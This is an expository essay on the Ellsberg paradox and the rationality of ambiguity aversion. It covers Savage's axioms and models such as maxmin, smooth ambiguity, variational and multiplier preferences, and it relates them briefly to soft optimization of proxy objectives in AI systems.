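# Whether ambiguity aversion is rational, and whether its defences also support AI systems that do not fully maximize

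## The Ellsberg choices and the Bayesian rule they break

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose value depends less on unknown probabilities. It can conflict with the standard rule for choice under uncertainty, which is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. The dispute began in 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg described imaginary bets on coloured balls in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. He reported that many thoughtful people choose among these bets in a way that no assignment of probabilities can explain. Some theorists think these people are responding sensibly to thin evidence, and others think they are making a mistake. A similar disagreement has come up about AI systems that pursue goals their designers could specify only roughly.

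### States, acts and expected utility

A state is one way the world might turn out, described as fully as the decision needs. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. For example, the act of carrying an umbrella keeps a walker dry in the state where it rains, and in the state where it doesn't, the walker has carried the umbrella for nothing. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. Probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a state is, and the probabilities of all the states add up to 1. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. An act that gives 10 units of utility with probability 1/2, and nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5.

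The prizes below are in utility, not money. People who dislike gambling with money usually value a second hundred dollars less than the first, and their utilities already reflect this. Ordinary caution about money therefore cannot explain the choices that follow.

Under risk, the agent knows the odds, as with a fair die. Under ambiguity, the evidence does not fix a single probability. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921 between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey a short list of axioms, the agent behaves as though it had given every state a single probability and then maximized expected utility. An observer can work out these probabilities from the agent's bets, without any observed frequencies. For example, someone who would rather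 bet on rain than on sun for the same prize counts as thinking rain more likely. If every rational agent must obey the axioms, then every rational agent has a probability for every state, and unknown odds call for no special treatment. "Bayesian" here means someone who holds that view.

### Four bets on one urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are black and the other 60 are red or yellow, in a proportion the agent does not know. Someone draws one ball at random. Each of the four bets pays 10 units of utility if the ball has a winning colour and 0 otherwise.

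| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow | Expected utility if the urn holds *r* red balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1, on black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33, whatever *r* is |
| f2, on red | 0 | 10 | 0 | *r*/9, so between 0 and 6.67 |
| f3, on black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 − *r*/9, so between 3.33 and 10 |
| f4, on red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67, whatever *r* is |

(In Ellsberg's own version the 30 balls are red and the 60 are black or yellow. The relabelling changes nothing.)

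Many people choose f1 over f2, and many of them also choose f4 over f3. Both choices are appealing because the chance of winning is known, at 30 in 90 for f1 and 60 in 90 for f4, while the chances for f2 and f3 depend on the unknown split.

Suppose such a person assigns probabilities *b* to black, *r̂* to red and *y* to yellow. The expected utility of f1 is 10*b* and that of f2 is 10*r̂*, so preferring f1 means that *b* > *r̂*. The expected utility of f4 is 10(*r̂* + *y*) and that of f3 is 10(*b* + *y*), so preferring f4 means that *r̂* + *y* > *b* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *r̂* > *b*, which contradicts the first inequality. Siniscalchi, in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, puts the same proof in terms of likelihood. The person bets as though black were more likely than red, but also as though "black or yellow" were less likely than "red or yellow".

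The proof does not assume that *b* is 1/3, and it works for a prize of any size. Distrust of whoever filled the urn does not explain the choices either. Someone who suspects that it holds very few red balls has good reason to choose f1 over f2, but also to choose f3 over f4, since few red balls means many yellow ones. Suspicion could explain both choices only if the person expected few red balls for the first choice and many for the second.

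An agent who thinks red and yellow equally likely, and so gives each colour a probability of 1/3, is indifferent between f1 and f2 and also between f3 and f4. But the common choices are hard to explain as harmless tie-breaking in favour of known odds, because Ellsberg reported that many people still prefer to bet on black after someone removes one black ball from the urn. With 29 black balls out of 89, f1 is worth about 3.26 and f2 about 3.37 if red and yellow are equally likely. These people therefore accept a slightly lower expected value to avoid the unknown odds.

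Ellsberg also gave a version with two urns. One holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and the other holds exactly 50 of each. Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but whichever colour they bet on, they prefer to draw from the 50–50 urn. If these preferences reflected probabilities, red and black would each have a probability below 1/2 in the unknown urn, which is impossible because the two must sum to 1. Knight had discussed nearly the same comparison and expected that a person who did not know the ratio would have to act as if the chances were equal. On Ellsberg's evidence, people do not feel they have to, and their preferences hardly change if they first draw a small sample from the unknown urn and find equal numbers of each colour.

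### The sure-thing principle

The four bets test one of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, which says that states in which two acts give the same outcome should not affect the choice between them. In the yellow column of the table, f1 and f2 both pay 0. Changing only those two entries to 10 turns f1 into f3 and f2 into f4. Since the change is the same for both acts, the principle requires anyone who prefers f1 to f2 to prefer f3 to f4 as well. Choosing f1 and f4 therefore violates the principle, as does the rarer pattern of choosing f2 and f3.

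The argument for the principle considers two cases. If the ball is yellow, the two acts on offer pay the same. If it is not yellow, the agent is choosing between a bet on black and a bet on red, whether the original choice was between f1 and f2 or between f3 and f4. The yellow payoff does not affect the comparison in either case, so it is hard to see how it could matter before the draw. Savage wrote that, apart perhaps from the requirement that preferences form a consistent ranking, he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance".

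Someone who chooses f1 and f4 has to deny that the cases can be judged one at a time like this. The table shows their grounds for denying it. In f4, the prize on yellow combines the yellow balls with the red ones, which turns an unknown number of winning balls into exactly 60. In f3, the same prize turns a known number into an unknown one. The central question in the dispute is whether this effect on the odds is a legitimate reason for choice, given that it disappears when the cases are considered separately.

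### What Ellsberg claimed

Ellsberg found Savage's axioms plausible as standards for most decisions and thought people would follow them on reflection in most situations. He challenged them only for what he called ambiguous situations, where people have low confidence in any particular estimate of the probabilities. The evidence in these situations may be scanty, or it may be plentiful but conflicting or of doubtful reliability. His examples included the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

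Ellsberg also pointed out that every bet has a worst outcome of 0 and a best outcome of 10, so a rule that looked only at those outcomes would leave people indifferent and cannot explain why some choose f1 and f4. He suggested that these people form a best estimate of the probabilities, doubt it, and give some extra weight to the lowest expected utility that still seems reasonable. Later theorists developed this proposal into formal models. Ellsberg called this conservatism and distinguished it from pessimism, because these people do not believe that the urn is stacked against them.

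Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian objecting that the estimate already weights the bad possibilities by their likelihood, so giving them more weight counts them twice. His cautious chooser answers that the estimate rests on very little. Such choosers would accept it if only pennies were at stake, but when the stakes are important, they want an act whose expected value varies little with the estimated probabilities, provided it gives up little expected value on the best estimate. This is some reason for caution, but it seems to me weaker than it sounds for the urn, where nobody has said what goes wrong if the estimate is off. Ellsberg found neither this rationale nor the arguments against it "uniquely compelling", and he saw no obvious basis for saying that people who choose this way would do worse in the long run.

 

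### How Savage and other Bayesians reacted

Ellsberg tried the bets on colleagues, several of them leading theorists. Paul Samuelson, Gerard Debreu and Robert Schlaifer kept to the axioms, or said they would. Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey broke the axioms cheerfully. Howard Raiffa, a Harvard statistician, tended to break them and feel guilty. Ellsberg listed Savage himself among those who thought their choices over and still wished to keep them.

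That report matters because of how Savage had dealt with an earlier challenge. In 1952 the French economist Maurice Allais offered him gambles with known odds, and Savage's answers broke his own axioms. After reflecting, Savage reversed a preference and said he had corrected an error. Zappia (2016) explains in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Validation of Normative Propositions* that Savage thereby accepted a test for theories of rational choice, in which a person who finds that a theory conflicts with a firm preference must reflect and give up one or the other. Ellsberg adopted this test and argued that the axioms fail it in his urn examples. In his 1962 doctoral thesis he called the axioms "eminently reasonable" but denied that they were "uniquely reasonable".

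Savage never answered Ellsberg at length in print. Zappia (2021), in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, went through Savage's letters and found none in which he denied making the choices Ellsberg reported. In March 1962 Savage told the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's idea, but that he could not get clear about it. Two months later he wrote to the economist William Fellner, who had made a similar criticism, that for his normative purpose Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on his own book. By June 1963 he was conceding to Fellner that his assumptions were unsatisfactory in some ways, though still almost the best he could propose, and in July he added that he hoped he "would not be blind to a better system". In 1964 he told de Finetti that their joint paper seemed to him to exaggerate somewhat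 in claiming that anyone who does not act on some probability distribution risks needless loss.

Zappia concludes that Savage held back out of methodological caution and did not reject the substance of the criticism. The letters are better evidence of this caution than of any sympathy for ambiguity aversion as a standard of rationality. Savage wanted a rival set of axioms before he would give up his own, and neither Ellsberg nor Fellner had one.

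Other Bayesians were firmer. De Finetti wrote to Ellsberg that he could see many reasons why people might not maximize expected utility, but would call no other criterion rational. Raiffa thought the choices showed that people needed teaching, and reported that people who first broke the axioms changed their choices to fit them once they saw the problem laid out differently. In one of his versions, a fair coin is tossed, and people compare two packages. The first gives f1 on heads and f4 on tails, and the second gives f2 on heads and f3 on tails. Whatever colour is drawn from the urn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both give a chance of 1/2. Yet someone who prefers f1 to f2 and f4 to f3 seems to prefer the first package whichever way the coin lands. Ellsberg replied in his thesis that Raiffa's reformulation suppressed information that mattered in the original choices.

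### The normative question, for people and for AI systems

How often people choose f1 and f4 is a descriptive question. Ellsberg had only informal answers to it. He ran no experiments, as Siniscalchi points out, though later studies found similar patterns. Even if most people made these choices, that would not make them rational. The normative question is whether an agent should choose f1 and f4 if it knows everything about the urn except the split between red and yellow, understands the sure-thing principle and the contradiction above, and has had time to reflect. A strict Bayesian answers that rationality forbids these choices. Ellsberg claimed only that rationality permits them, not that it requires them, and he allowed that people who choose f2 and f3 might have a similar rationale. The descriptive evidence is relevant to the normative question only through Savage's test, where it matters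 whether people keep their choices after they have understood the objection.

An AI system often pursues a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in, such as a score from human raters, for the true objective its designers want achieved. Soft optimization means pursuing the proxy but stopping short of its maximum, as a quantilizer does by choosing at random among the better-scoring of a set of fairly safe actions. For actions close to what people already do, there may be good evidence about how well a high score goes with a good result. The action with the highest score may be unlike anything in that evidence, so that its true value, like the value of f2, depends on something nobody has measured. A familiar action with a decent score is more like f1. Ellsberg noticed that his cautious rule would often favour familiar strategies over innovations in this way. The urn differs in one respect, because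 the unknown number of red balls could as easily favour f2 as count against it, and an even-handed Bayesian is therefore indifferent between f1 and f2. If the designers already expect extreme scores to go with bad results, expected utility alone gives them a reason to hold back. This leaves open whether soft optimization needs any further justification and, if so, whether the arguments for choosing f1 and f4 can provide it.

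## Models of ambiguity aversion

Savage wanted a rival set of axioms before he would give up his own, and economists began to supply them in the 1980s. Their models keep much of the standard theory, including a utility for every outcome, but the agent does not average several possible probability distributions into one, as a Bayesian would. Below, EU(f, P) is the expected utility of act f if P is the right distribution over states, and *r* is again the number of red balls in the urn.

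### The worst case over a set of priors

The best-known model comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which they published in final form in 1989. A prior is a probability distribution that an agent holds before seeing further evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler suppose that a person with too little information to form one prior treats a whole set C of them as possible, and values an act by its lowest expected utility over that set:

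V(f) = the minimum of EU(f, P) over all P in C

Choosing the act with the highest V is called maxmin expected utility. Every prior for the urn gives black a probability of 1/3. Suppose the priors in C give red every probability from 0 to 2/3. Then f1, the bet on black, is worth 10/3 and f4, the bet on red or yellow, is worth 20/3, because each has the same expected utility under every prior. The bet on red, f2, is worth 0, since there may be no red balls. The bet on black or yellow, f3, is worth 10/3, since all 60 balls that aren't black may be red. The agent therefore chooses f1 over f2 and f4 over f3.

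The worst case this agent considers depends on the bet. For f2 it is an urn with no red balls, and for f3 it is an urn with 60. Ilut and Schneider (2022), in *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, attribute the model's success with Ellsberg's choices to this shift. The Bayesian account led to a contradiction because it used the same probabilities for both choices.

If the red share can be anything from 0 to 2/3, f1 and f3 are both worth 10/3, which is odd because f3 pays whatever f1 pays and also pays on yellow. A smaller set avoids this and still gives Ellsberg's pattern, as long as it includes red shares both below and above 1/3. For example, an agent who is sure that the urn holds between 20 and 40 red balls values f2 at 2.22 and f3 at 5.56. Ellsberg's own suggestion, a best estimate with some extra weight on the worst reasonable case, is also a form of maxmin. With three quarters of the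 weight on an estimate of 30 red balls and one quarter on the worst possible urn for each bet, f2 is worth 2.5 and f3 is worth 5.83, which are the maxmin values for a red share between 1/4 and 5/12.

### Hedging and the axioms behind maxmin

The axioms are about mixtures of acts. In each state, an equal mixture of two acts gives a 50% chance of each act's outcome, so its utility is the average of theirs. The standard independence axiom requires someone who prefers f to g to also prefer a mixture of f and any third act h to a mixture of g and h in the same proportions.

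The third act here is the bet on yellow, f5. Mixing f1 equally with f5 gives 5 units on black or yellow, which is f3 at half stakes. Mixing f2 equally with f5 gives 5 units on red or yellow, which is f4 at half stakes. Independence therefore requires anyone who prefers f1 to f2 to prefer f3 to f4 at half stakes. Halving a bet's stakes is the same as mixing it equally with a sure 0, so independence requires the same preference at full stakes. Anyone who chooses f1 and f4 has to reject the axiom.

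Hedging gives them a reason, because the bets on red and yellow depend on the unknown proportion in opposite ways and so offset each other. Their equal mixture is worth 5 units on each of the 60 balls that are not black, so its expected value is 5 × 60/90 = 10/3 whatever the proportion. A maxmin agent with the full set of priors values f2 and f5 at 0 each and their mixture at 10/3. Adding f5 to f1 has the opposite effect, because it makes a bet with known odds depend on the number of yellow balls.

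Gilboa and Schmeidler object to full independence because it ignores hedging. They replace it with two axioms:

- Certainty independence keeps the independence requirement only where the third act is constant, meaning that it gives the same outcome in every state. A constant act cannot offset anything, so mixing it in gives the agent no new reason to change the ranking.
- Uncertainty aversion says that if an agent is indifferent between f and g, then any mixture of them is at least as good as f.

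The other axioms are standard. The agent ranks all acts consistently, small changes in a mixture do not cause jumps in the ranking, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies all the axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors such that the agent ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over those priors. If the agent prefers some act to another, its preferences determine the set of priors uniquely. This was the kind of alternative Savage had asked for, although a consistent set of axioms can still describe an unreasonable agent.

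The uncertainty-aversion axiom does not by itself imply Ellsberg's choices. Machina and Siniscalchi's *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* reports a counterexample by the economist Larry Epstein, which also fits maxmin. Suppose an agent thinks the probability of black could be anywhere from 1/12 to 2/3, and the probabilities of red and yellow are each between 1/6 and 1/2. Bets f1 to f4 are then worth 0.83, 1.67, 5 and 3.33, so the agent chooses f2 and f3, the reverse of the usual pattern. Like any maxmin agent, this one likes hedging, but it treats black as the most doubtful colour. Explaining Ellsberg's choices therefore requires both a taste for hedging and beliefs that match the known count of 30 black balls.

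### Separating beliefs from attitudes

The set of priors in maxmin reflects both what an agent believes and how cautious they are. An agent who values f2 at 2.22 and f3 at 5.56 may be sure that the urn holds 20 to 40 red balls and look only at the worst case. But an agent who thinks any number from 0 to 60 is possible, and gives two thirds of the weight to the worst case and one third to the best, values every bet on this urn the same as the first agent does. We cannot tell from their choices whether they differ in beliefs or in caution. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) notes that a larger set can mean either less information or more caution.

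Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, give these jobs to different parts of the formula. Their agent has a probability μ(P) for each distribution P being the right one, and a function φ that transforms expected utilities before the agent averages them:

V(f) = the sum of μ(P) × φ(EU(f, P)) over all P

If φ is linear, the agent averages the distributions and is an ordinary Bayesian. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as expected utility rises, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies with P. The utility function u still represents the agent's attitude to known risks.

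Suppose the agent thinks that the urn holds either no red balls or 60, with equal probability, and that φ is the square root. The possible expected utilities of f2 are 0 and 6.67. Their square roots average 1.29, which is the square root of 1.67, so the agent values f2 the same as a sure utility of 1.67, its certainty equivalent. The same calculation gives 6.22 for f3. The expected utilities of f1 and f4 don't vary, so their certainty equivalents are simply 3.33 and 6.67. The agent therefore chooses f1 over f2 and f4 over f3 but, unlike the extreme maxmin agent, values f3 well above f1.

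Beliefs and attitude to ambiguity can now vary separately. If φ stays the same but the agent thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 60 equally likely, f2 rises to 2.93 and f3 to 6.52, because the extreme urns have become less likely. If the agent keeps its beliefs about the original two urns but φ(x) = −exp(−x), f2 falls to 0.69 and f3 to 4.03. With φ(x) = −exp(−αx), the values approach the maxmin values, 0 and 3.33, as α grows without limit. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that maxmin is in this sense the limit of their model as ambiguity aversion becomes infinite.

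The models also treat small bets differently. Suppose an agent with a sure 10 units is offered a side bet that adds *t* units if the ball is red and subtracts *t* if it is yellow. Under maxmin with the full set of priors, the bet lowers the value of the agent's position by 0.67*t*, and so does the opposite bet. The square-root agent with the two extreme urns loses about 0.011 when *t* is 1 and about 0.00011 when *t* is 0.1. At low enough stakes, a bonus worth a small fraction of the stake would persuade this agent to take either side, while the maxmin agent would refuse both sides unless the bonus were at least two thirds of the stake. Ilut and Schneider use this feature of maxmin to explain why many investors stay out of unfamiliar markets. The feature is less attractive as an ideal of rationality, because Ellsberg's cautious choosers were supposed to accept their best estimate when only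 pennies were at stake.

A drawback of the smooth model is that, to find μ and φ, an observer needs to know how the agent would bet on which distribution is right. Such a bet can be settled for an urn by opening it and counting the balls, but there may be no way to settle one on rival theories of the economy. Klibanoff and colleagues grant that such preferences may not be observable. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the model from preferences over ordinary acts alone, focusing especially on agents who believe that data could reveal the true distribution.

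Where observers can settle the bets, it is less clear that the model is about missing probabilities. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that the agent then has precise odds for both the contents of the urn and the draw, but is more averse to risk from one source than from the other. The agent cannot defend choosing f1 and f4 by saying that the evidence fails to fix a probability, since μ supplies one. The agent has to argue instead that an estimate based on little evidence deserves more caution than known odds, even when the two probabilities are equal.

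### Penalties on less plausible distributions

Maxmin counts every prior in the set fully and every prior outside it not at all. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini replaced this sharp boundary in 2006 with a cost c(P), which is higher for less plausible distributions. Their variational preferences, as Machina and Siniscalchi set them out, value an act by

V(f) = the minimum of EU(f, P) + c(P) over all P

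At least one distribution has a penalty of zero or nearly zero. A distribution with a high penalty rarely gives the minimum, so it has little influence on the choice. If the penalty is zero for distributions in C and infinite for all others, the model reduces to maxmin.

Suppose that an urn with *r* red balls has a penalty of (*r* − 30)²/270. For f2, the sum of expected utility and penalty is lowest at 15 red balls, where the expected utility is 1.67 and the penalty is 0.83, so f2 is worth 2.5. For f3, the sum is lowest at 45 red balls, and f3 is worth 5.83. These happen to equal the values from Ellsberg's rule above, but they change differently with the stakes. If the prize is 1 unit instead of 10, an agent with variational preferences values f2 at 0.325, only 2.5% below its expected utility with 30 red balls. The reduction is 25% at the full prize, whereas under Ellsberg's rule it is 25%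 at any prize. Variational preferences can therefore represent an agent who treats a doubtful estimate as good enough when the stakes are small.

This flexibility comes from weakening certainty independence again. If an agent prefers f to g after mixing both with a constant act, the ranking must stay the same when another constant act replaces the first in the same proportion. The ranking may change if the proportion does, because that raises or lowers the stakes.

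Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, economists who study how to make policy with models that may be wrong, use a particular cost. Their agent has a reference distribution Q and pays θ × R(P‖Q) for moving to P. Here R is relative entropy, the average under P of the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. It is 0 when P equals Q and grows as they move apart. The same measure, under the name of Kullback–Leibler divergence, appears in penalties on AI policies. The multiplier θ sets how much the agent trusts Q, and a high θ makes departures expensive. The minimum then has an exact solution:

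V(f) = −θ log E[exp(−u(f)/θ)], with the expectation taken under Q

In the urn example, the values of the bets depend on what Q is a distribution over. Suppose first that Q is over the urn's composition, with 0 and 60 red balls equally likely, and that the agent treats the odds of drawing each colour from a given urn as known. The utility in the formula is then the bet's expected utility for each composition. With θ = 1, the formula is the same as that of the smooth model with φ(x) = −exp(−x), so both give 0.69 for f2 and 4.03 for f3.

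Now let Q be about the colour of the drawn ball, with a probability of 1/3 for each colour and θ at 10. The agent values f1 and f2 equally, at 2.37, and f3 and f4 equally, at 5.47, so Ellsberg's pattern disappears. This is because relative entropy allows the worst case to lower the probability of black as easily as that of red, although the agent knows that 30 balls are black.

| Rule | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 |
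|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, red and yellow equally likely | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| Maxmin, 0 to 60 red balls | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Maxmin, 20 to 40 red balls | 3.33 | 2.22 | 5.56 | 6.67 |
| Smooth, square root, 0 or 60 red balls | 3.33 | 1.67 | 6.22 | 6.67 |
| Variational, cost (*r* − 30)²/270 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 5.83 | 6.67 |
| Multiplier on the composition, θ = 1 | 3.33 | 0.69 | 4.03 | 6.67 |
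| Multiplier on the colour drawn, θ = 10 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 5.47 | 5.47 |

The last row is an instance of a general result. In 2011 Tomasz Strzalecki worked out exactly which variational preferences are multiplier preferences and when an observer can recognize them. Ranking acts by the formula above is the same as ranking them by the expectation of −exp(−u/θ) under Q, which is ordinary expected utility with a more concave utility function. Machina and Siniscalchi explain that an observer who sees only choices among acts that give a definite prize in each state cannot distinguish a multiplier agent from a more risk-averse Bayesian. The observer can tell them apart when the choices also include lotteries with known odds, because the multiplier agent evaluates those with u itself. Among acts with definite prizes, then, the multiplier agent obeys the sure-thing principle, so a Bayesian cannot fault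 those choices as inconsistent.

### Leaving some acts unranked

All these agents can rank any two acts. Truman Bewley, in work that began in the 1980s, gave up that assumption instead. His agent also has a set of priors, but prefers f to g only if f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. With the full set of priors for the urn, f1 is worth 3.33 and f2 is worth anything from 0 to 6.67, so the agent cannot rank them. It cannot rank f3 and f4 either.

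Bewley added a rule of inertia for such cases, in which the agent keeps the current option unless another is better under every prior. An agent who holds either f1 or f2 keeps it when offered the other, so the theory permits f1 and f4 without favouring bets with known odds as such. It also satisfies independence, because mixing f and g with the same third act shrinks the difference between their expected utilities under each prior but never changes its sign. Someone who accepts Savage's reasons for the sure-thing principle can therefore still hold that thin evidence makes a difference, provided they allow that in some choices neither option is better.

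*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines Bewley's theory with maxmin, using the same set of priors for both. A choice is objectively rational if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior, and subjectively rational if it has the higher worst case. On this view, the preference for f1 over f2 is only subjectively rational. The evidence does not settle which is better, but the agent still has to choose, so it goes by the worst case.

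### Raiffa's coin

Hedging also creates a problem for ambiguity aversion. If mixing the bets on red and yellow removes the ambiguity, a person can remove it by tossing a fair coin and betting on red if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the value of *r*, the chance of winning is half of *r*/90 plus half of (60 − *r*)/90, which is 1/3. This is the same chance that f1 offers, so anyone free to choose between red and yellow has no need to pay extra for black. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) present this argument for two urns in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, and it works equally well for one.

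Raiffa's two packages use the same device. The first gives f1 on heads and f4 on tails, and the second gives f2 on heads and f3 on tails. Each is worth 5 for any given urn, yet someone who makes Ellsberg's choices should apparently prefer the first.

One reply is that it matters whether the coin is tossed before or after the unknown proportion is fixed. Suppose someone tosses the coin first and then fills the urn, perhaps knowing how the coin landed. The urn might then hold no red balls after heads and 60 after tails. The second package would win with probability 0 after heads and 1/3 after tails, so its overall chance could be as low as 1/6, and a maxmin agent would value it at 1.67. The first package would still be worth 5. In this case, Raiffa's claim that the packages are equally good is false, and the preference for the first is sensible. The hedge between red and yellow fails for the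 same reason, because the urn could be filled in the worst way for whichever bet the coin selects.

If the urn is filled before the coin toss, the same proportion applies to heads and tails, and the hedge works. This is the natural reading of Ellsberg's example, so the reply about timing does not justify a strict preference for the first package there. A maxmin agent can instead agree with Raiffa that both packages are worth 5, but reject the step from the separate preferences to a preference between packages, because that step relies on independence, which the agent has already given up. The agent still faces a problem with plans that change when information arrives. If it was indifferent between the packages and took the second, it would want to exchange f2 for f1 after heads and f3 for f4 after tails.

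Raiffa's argument also relies on combining the odds of the coin and the urn into a single probability, and some people do not combine odds even when they know them all. Machina and Siniscalchi describe a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy that added two urns to Ellsberg's pair. In one, every proportion of red to black balls was equally likely. The other was entirely red or entirely black, with equal chances. In both, a bet on either colour had a known 50% chance of winning. People who treated these as ordinary 50% bets were typically also indifferent to ambiguity. This suggests that many who avoid the unknown urn dislike chances that come in stages, even with known odds. Whether that dislike is a mistake is disputed. The economist Uzi Segal argued that people need not combine the stages if enough time passes between them, but in Ellsberg's example nothing has to happen between the agent's choice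 and the draw.

The coin helps only people who can choose their colour. K. R. W. Brewer made a similar point in 1963, arguing that Raiffa's comparison fails unless the person is free to bet on either an event or its opposite. Someone who can take f1 or f2 but cannot bet on yellow has no way to use a coin to hedge against the number of red balls. Tossing it to decide between f1 and f2 halves the exposure to the unknown proportion but does not remove it. Since Raiffa's coin gives no practical way to turn the unknown odds into known ones for that choice, the case against preferring f1 has to rest on the sure-thing principle itself.

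## Whether rationality requires a single probability

The Bayesian case against choosing both f1 and f4 has three premises:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms.
2. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as though it gave every state a single probability and maximized expected utility.
3. No single probability fits a preference for f1 over f2 together with a preference for f4 over f3.

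It follows that no rational agent has both preferences. The second and third premises have been proved, so most critics question whether rationality requires the axioms.

Savage did not think rationality always requires a single probability. He meant his theory for "small worlds", where an agent can think through every act and every state in advance. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve point out in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?* that he called its use elsewhere "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore (2017) adds that reasoning from axioms to theorems closes the mind to anything the formalism leaves out. But the urn is a very small world, with three states and only eight possible bets that win or lose on a colour, so an objection that applies only to large worlds does not justify choosing f1 and f4.

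### Whether beliefs need grounds

Savage's axioms do not require an agent to have any reason for its beliefs. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of someone who assigns zero probability to smoking being harmful. No evidence will change this person's mind, because Bayes's rule never raises a probability of zero. The person can satisfy every axiom and still be irrational. Gilboa and colleagues argue that rational beliefs must at least not contradict the evidence. By a stricter standard, an agent should hold only beliefs that evidence and reasoning support, so an agent that adopts a precise probability without such support is not fully rational.

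They imagine a listener at a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" who has never met either word and has to say how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. The listener might say 50%, since the claim is either true or false. But the two classes might be related in four ways, and treating those as equally likely gives 25%. The listener has no information about which division to use.

The same difficulty arises in important decisions, such as whether a government should go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Suppose the government's experts disagree, and war is the better choice if the probability that the country is building them is 90%, but peace is better if it is 20%. A government that picks 90% can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be unable to justify the war. Gilboa and colleagues describe two alternatives, neither of which they consider fully rational.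 The government can keep the peace unless it has good reasons to do otherwise, which gives up the requirement to rank every pair of acts. Or it can compare the worst case of each act, which gives up the sure-thing principle. Gilboa and colleagues argue that breaking an axiom is sometimes more rational than making up a probability. They conclude that some situations may have no fully rational choice, much as some moral dilemmas have no option that satisfies every moral principle.

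This case is harder to make for the urn. Nothing in the evidence distinguishes red from yellow, and the obvious ways of treating them evenly agree. Red has a probability of 1/3 whether the agent treats every number of red balls from 0 to 60 as equally likely or imagines that a coin toss decided the colour of each of the 60 balls. Gilboa and colleagues themselves find the axioms more compelling for one urn than for two. With one urn, anyone can check whether the ball was yellow, but with two, a state has to specify the draw from both, although the agent will bet on only one. The agent must also rank 16 conceivable acts when only four are on offer. The decision about war is similar, because each state has to specify what would happen with and without the war, and nobody will observe both.

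A Bayesian can also reply that a set of priors needs grounds, just as a single prior does. An agent who considers 20 to 40 red balls has to explain why the range is not 15 to 45. The full range from 0 to 60 avoids this arbitrary choice, but under maxmin the bet on red is then worth nothing. The smoking example does not show that coherence is optional, since rationality might require both coherence and grounds. These requirements conflict only if an agent must rank every pair of acts even when its evidence doesn't support a ranking. In *Rejoinder*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), who criticize ambiguity aversion, concede that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. This is a gap in the theory, but an agent could respond by leaving f1 and f2 unranked, so a preference for f1 needs a further argument.

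### Convincing others and not being proved wrong

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Gilboa, Maccheroni, Marinacci and Schmeidler, 2010) distinguishes two senses of rationality, which shows where such an argument would be needed. A choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the agent that it is wrong. In terms of logic, objectively rational preferences are like statements that follow from shared evidence, while subjectively rational ones only have to be free of contradiction.

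Nobody can prove that f1 is better than f2, so the paper derives that preference by adding an axiom called Caution. Under Caution, the agent favours an act with known odds unless there is proof that the alternative is at least as good. The paper describes this assumption as demanding. Suppose, for example, that the urn instead holds one black ball and 89 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. There is still no proof that a bet on red is at least as good as a bet on black, so the agent must favour black, which has only a 1 in 90 chance of winning.

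The agent can avoid this by using a smaller set of priors for choosing than for proving. But it must pick the smaller set without proof, and it could equally well pick a single prior and choose like a Bayesian. The framework therefore allows cautious agents to be rational without showing that Bayesians are mistaken. In this framework, whether an axiom holds for either kind of rationality depends on which arguments people find convincing, so the choice of axioms rests partly on evidence about people.

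### What people do after hearing the objection

Gilboa and Schmeidler had already proposed a test of this kind in 2001. An action is rational for a person who does not regret it after seeing the decision analysed, without any new information. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) adopts the test and illustrates it with a common error, judging an event less likely than one of its special cases. Most people are embarrassed once someone explains the error, so it counts as irrational for them. The test is close to the one Savage applied to himself after he met Allais. Under it, the same choice can be rational for one person and irrational for another, and the result may depend on how well the analyst argues.

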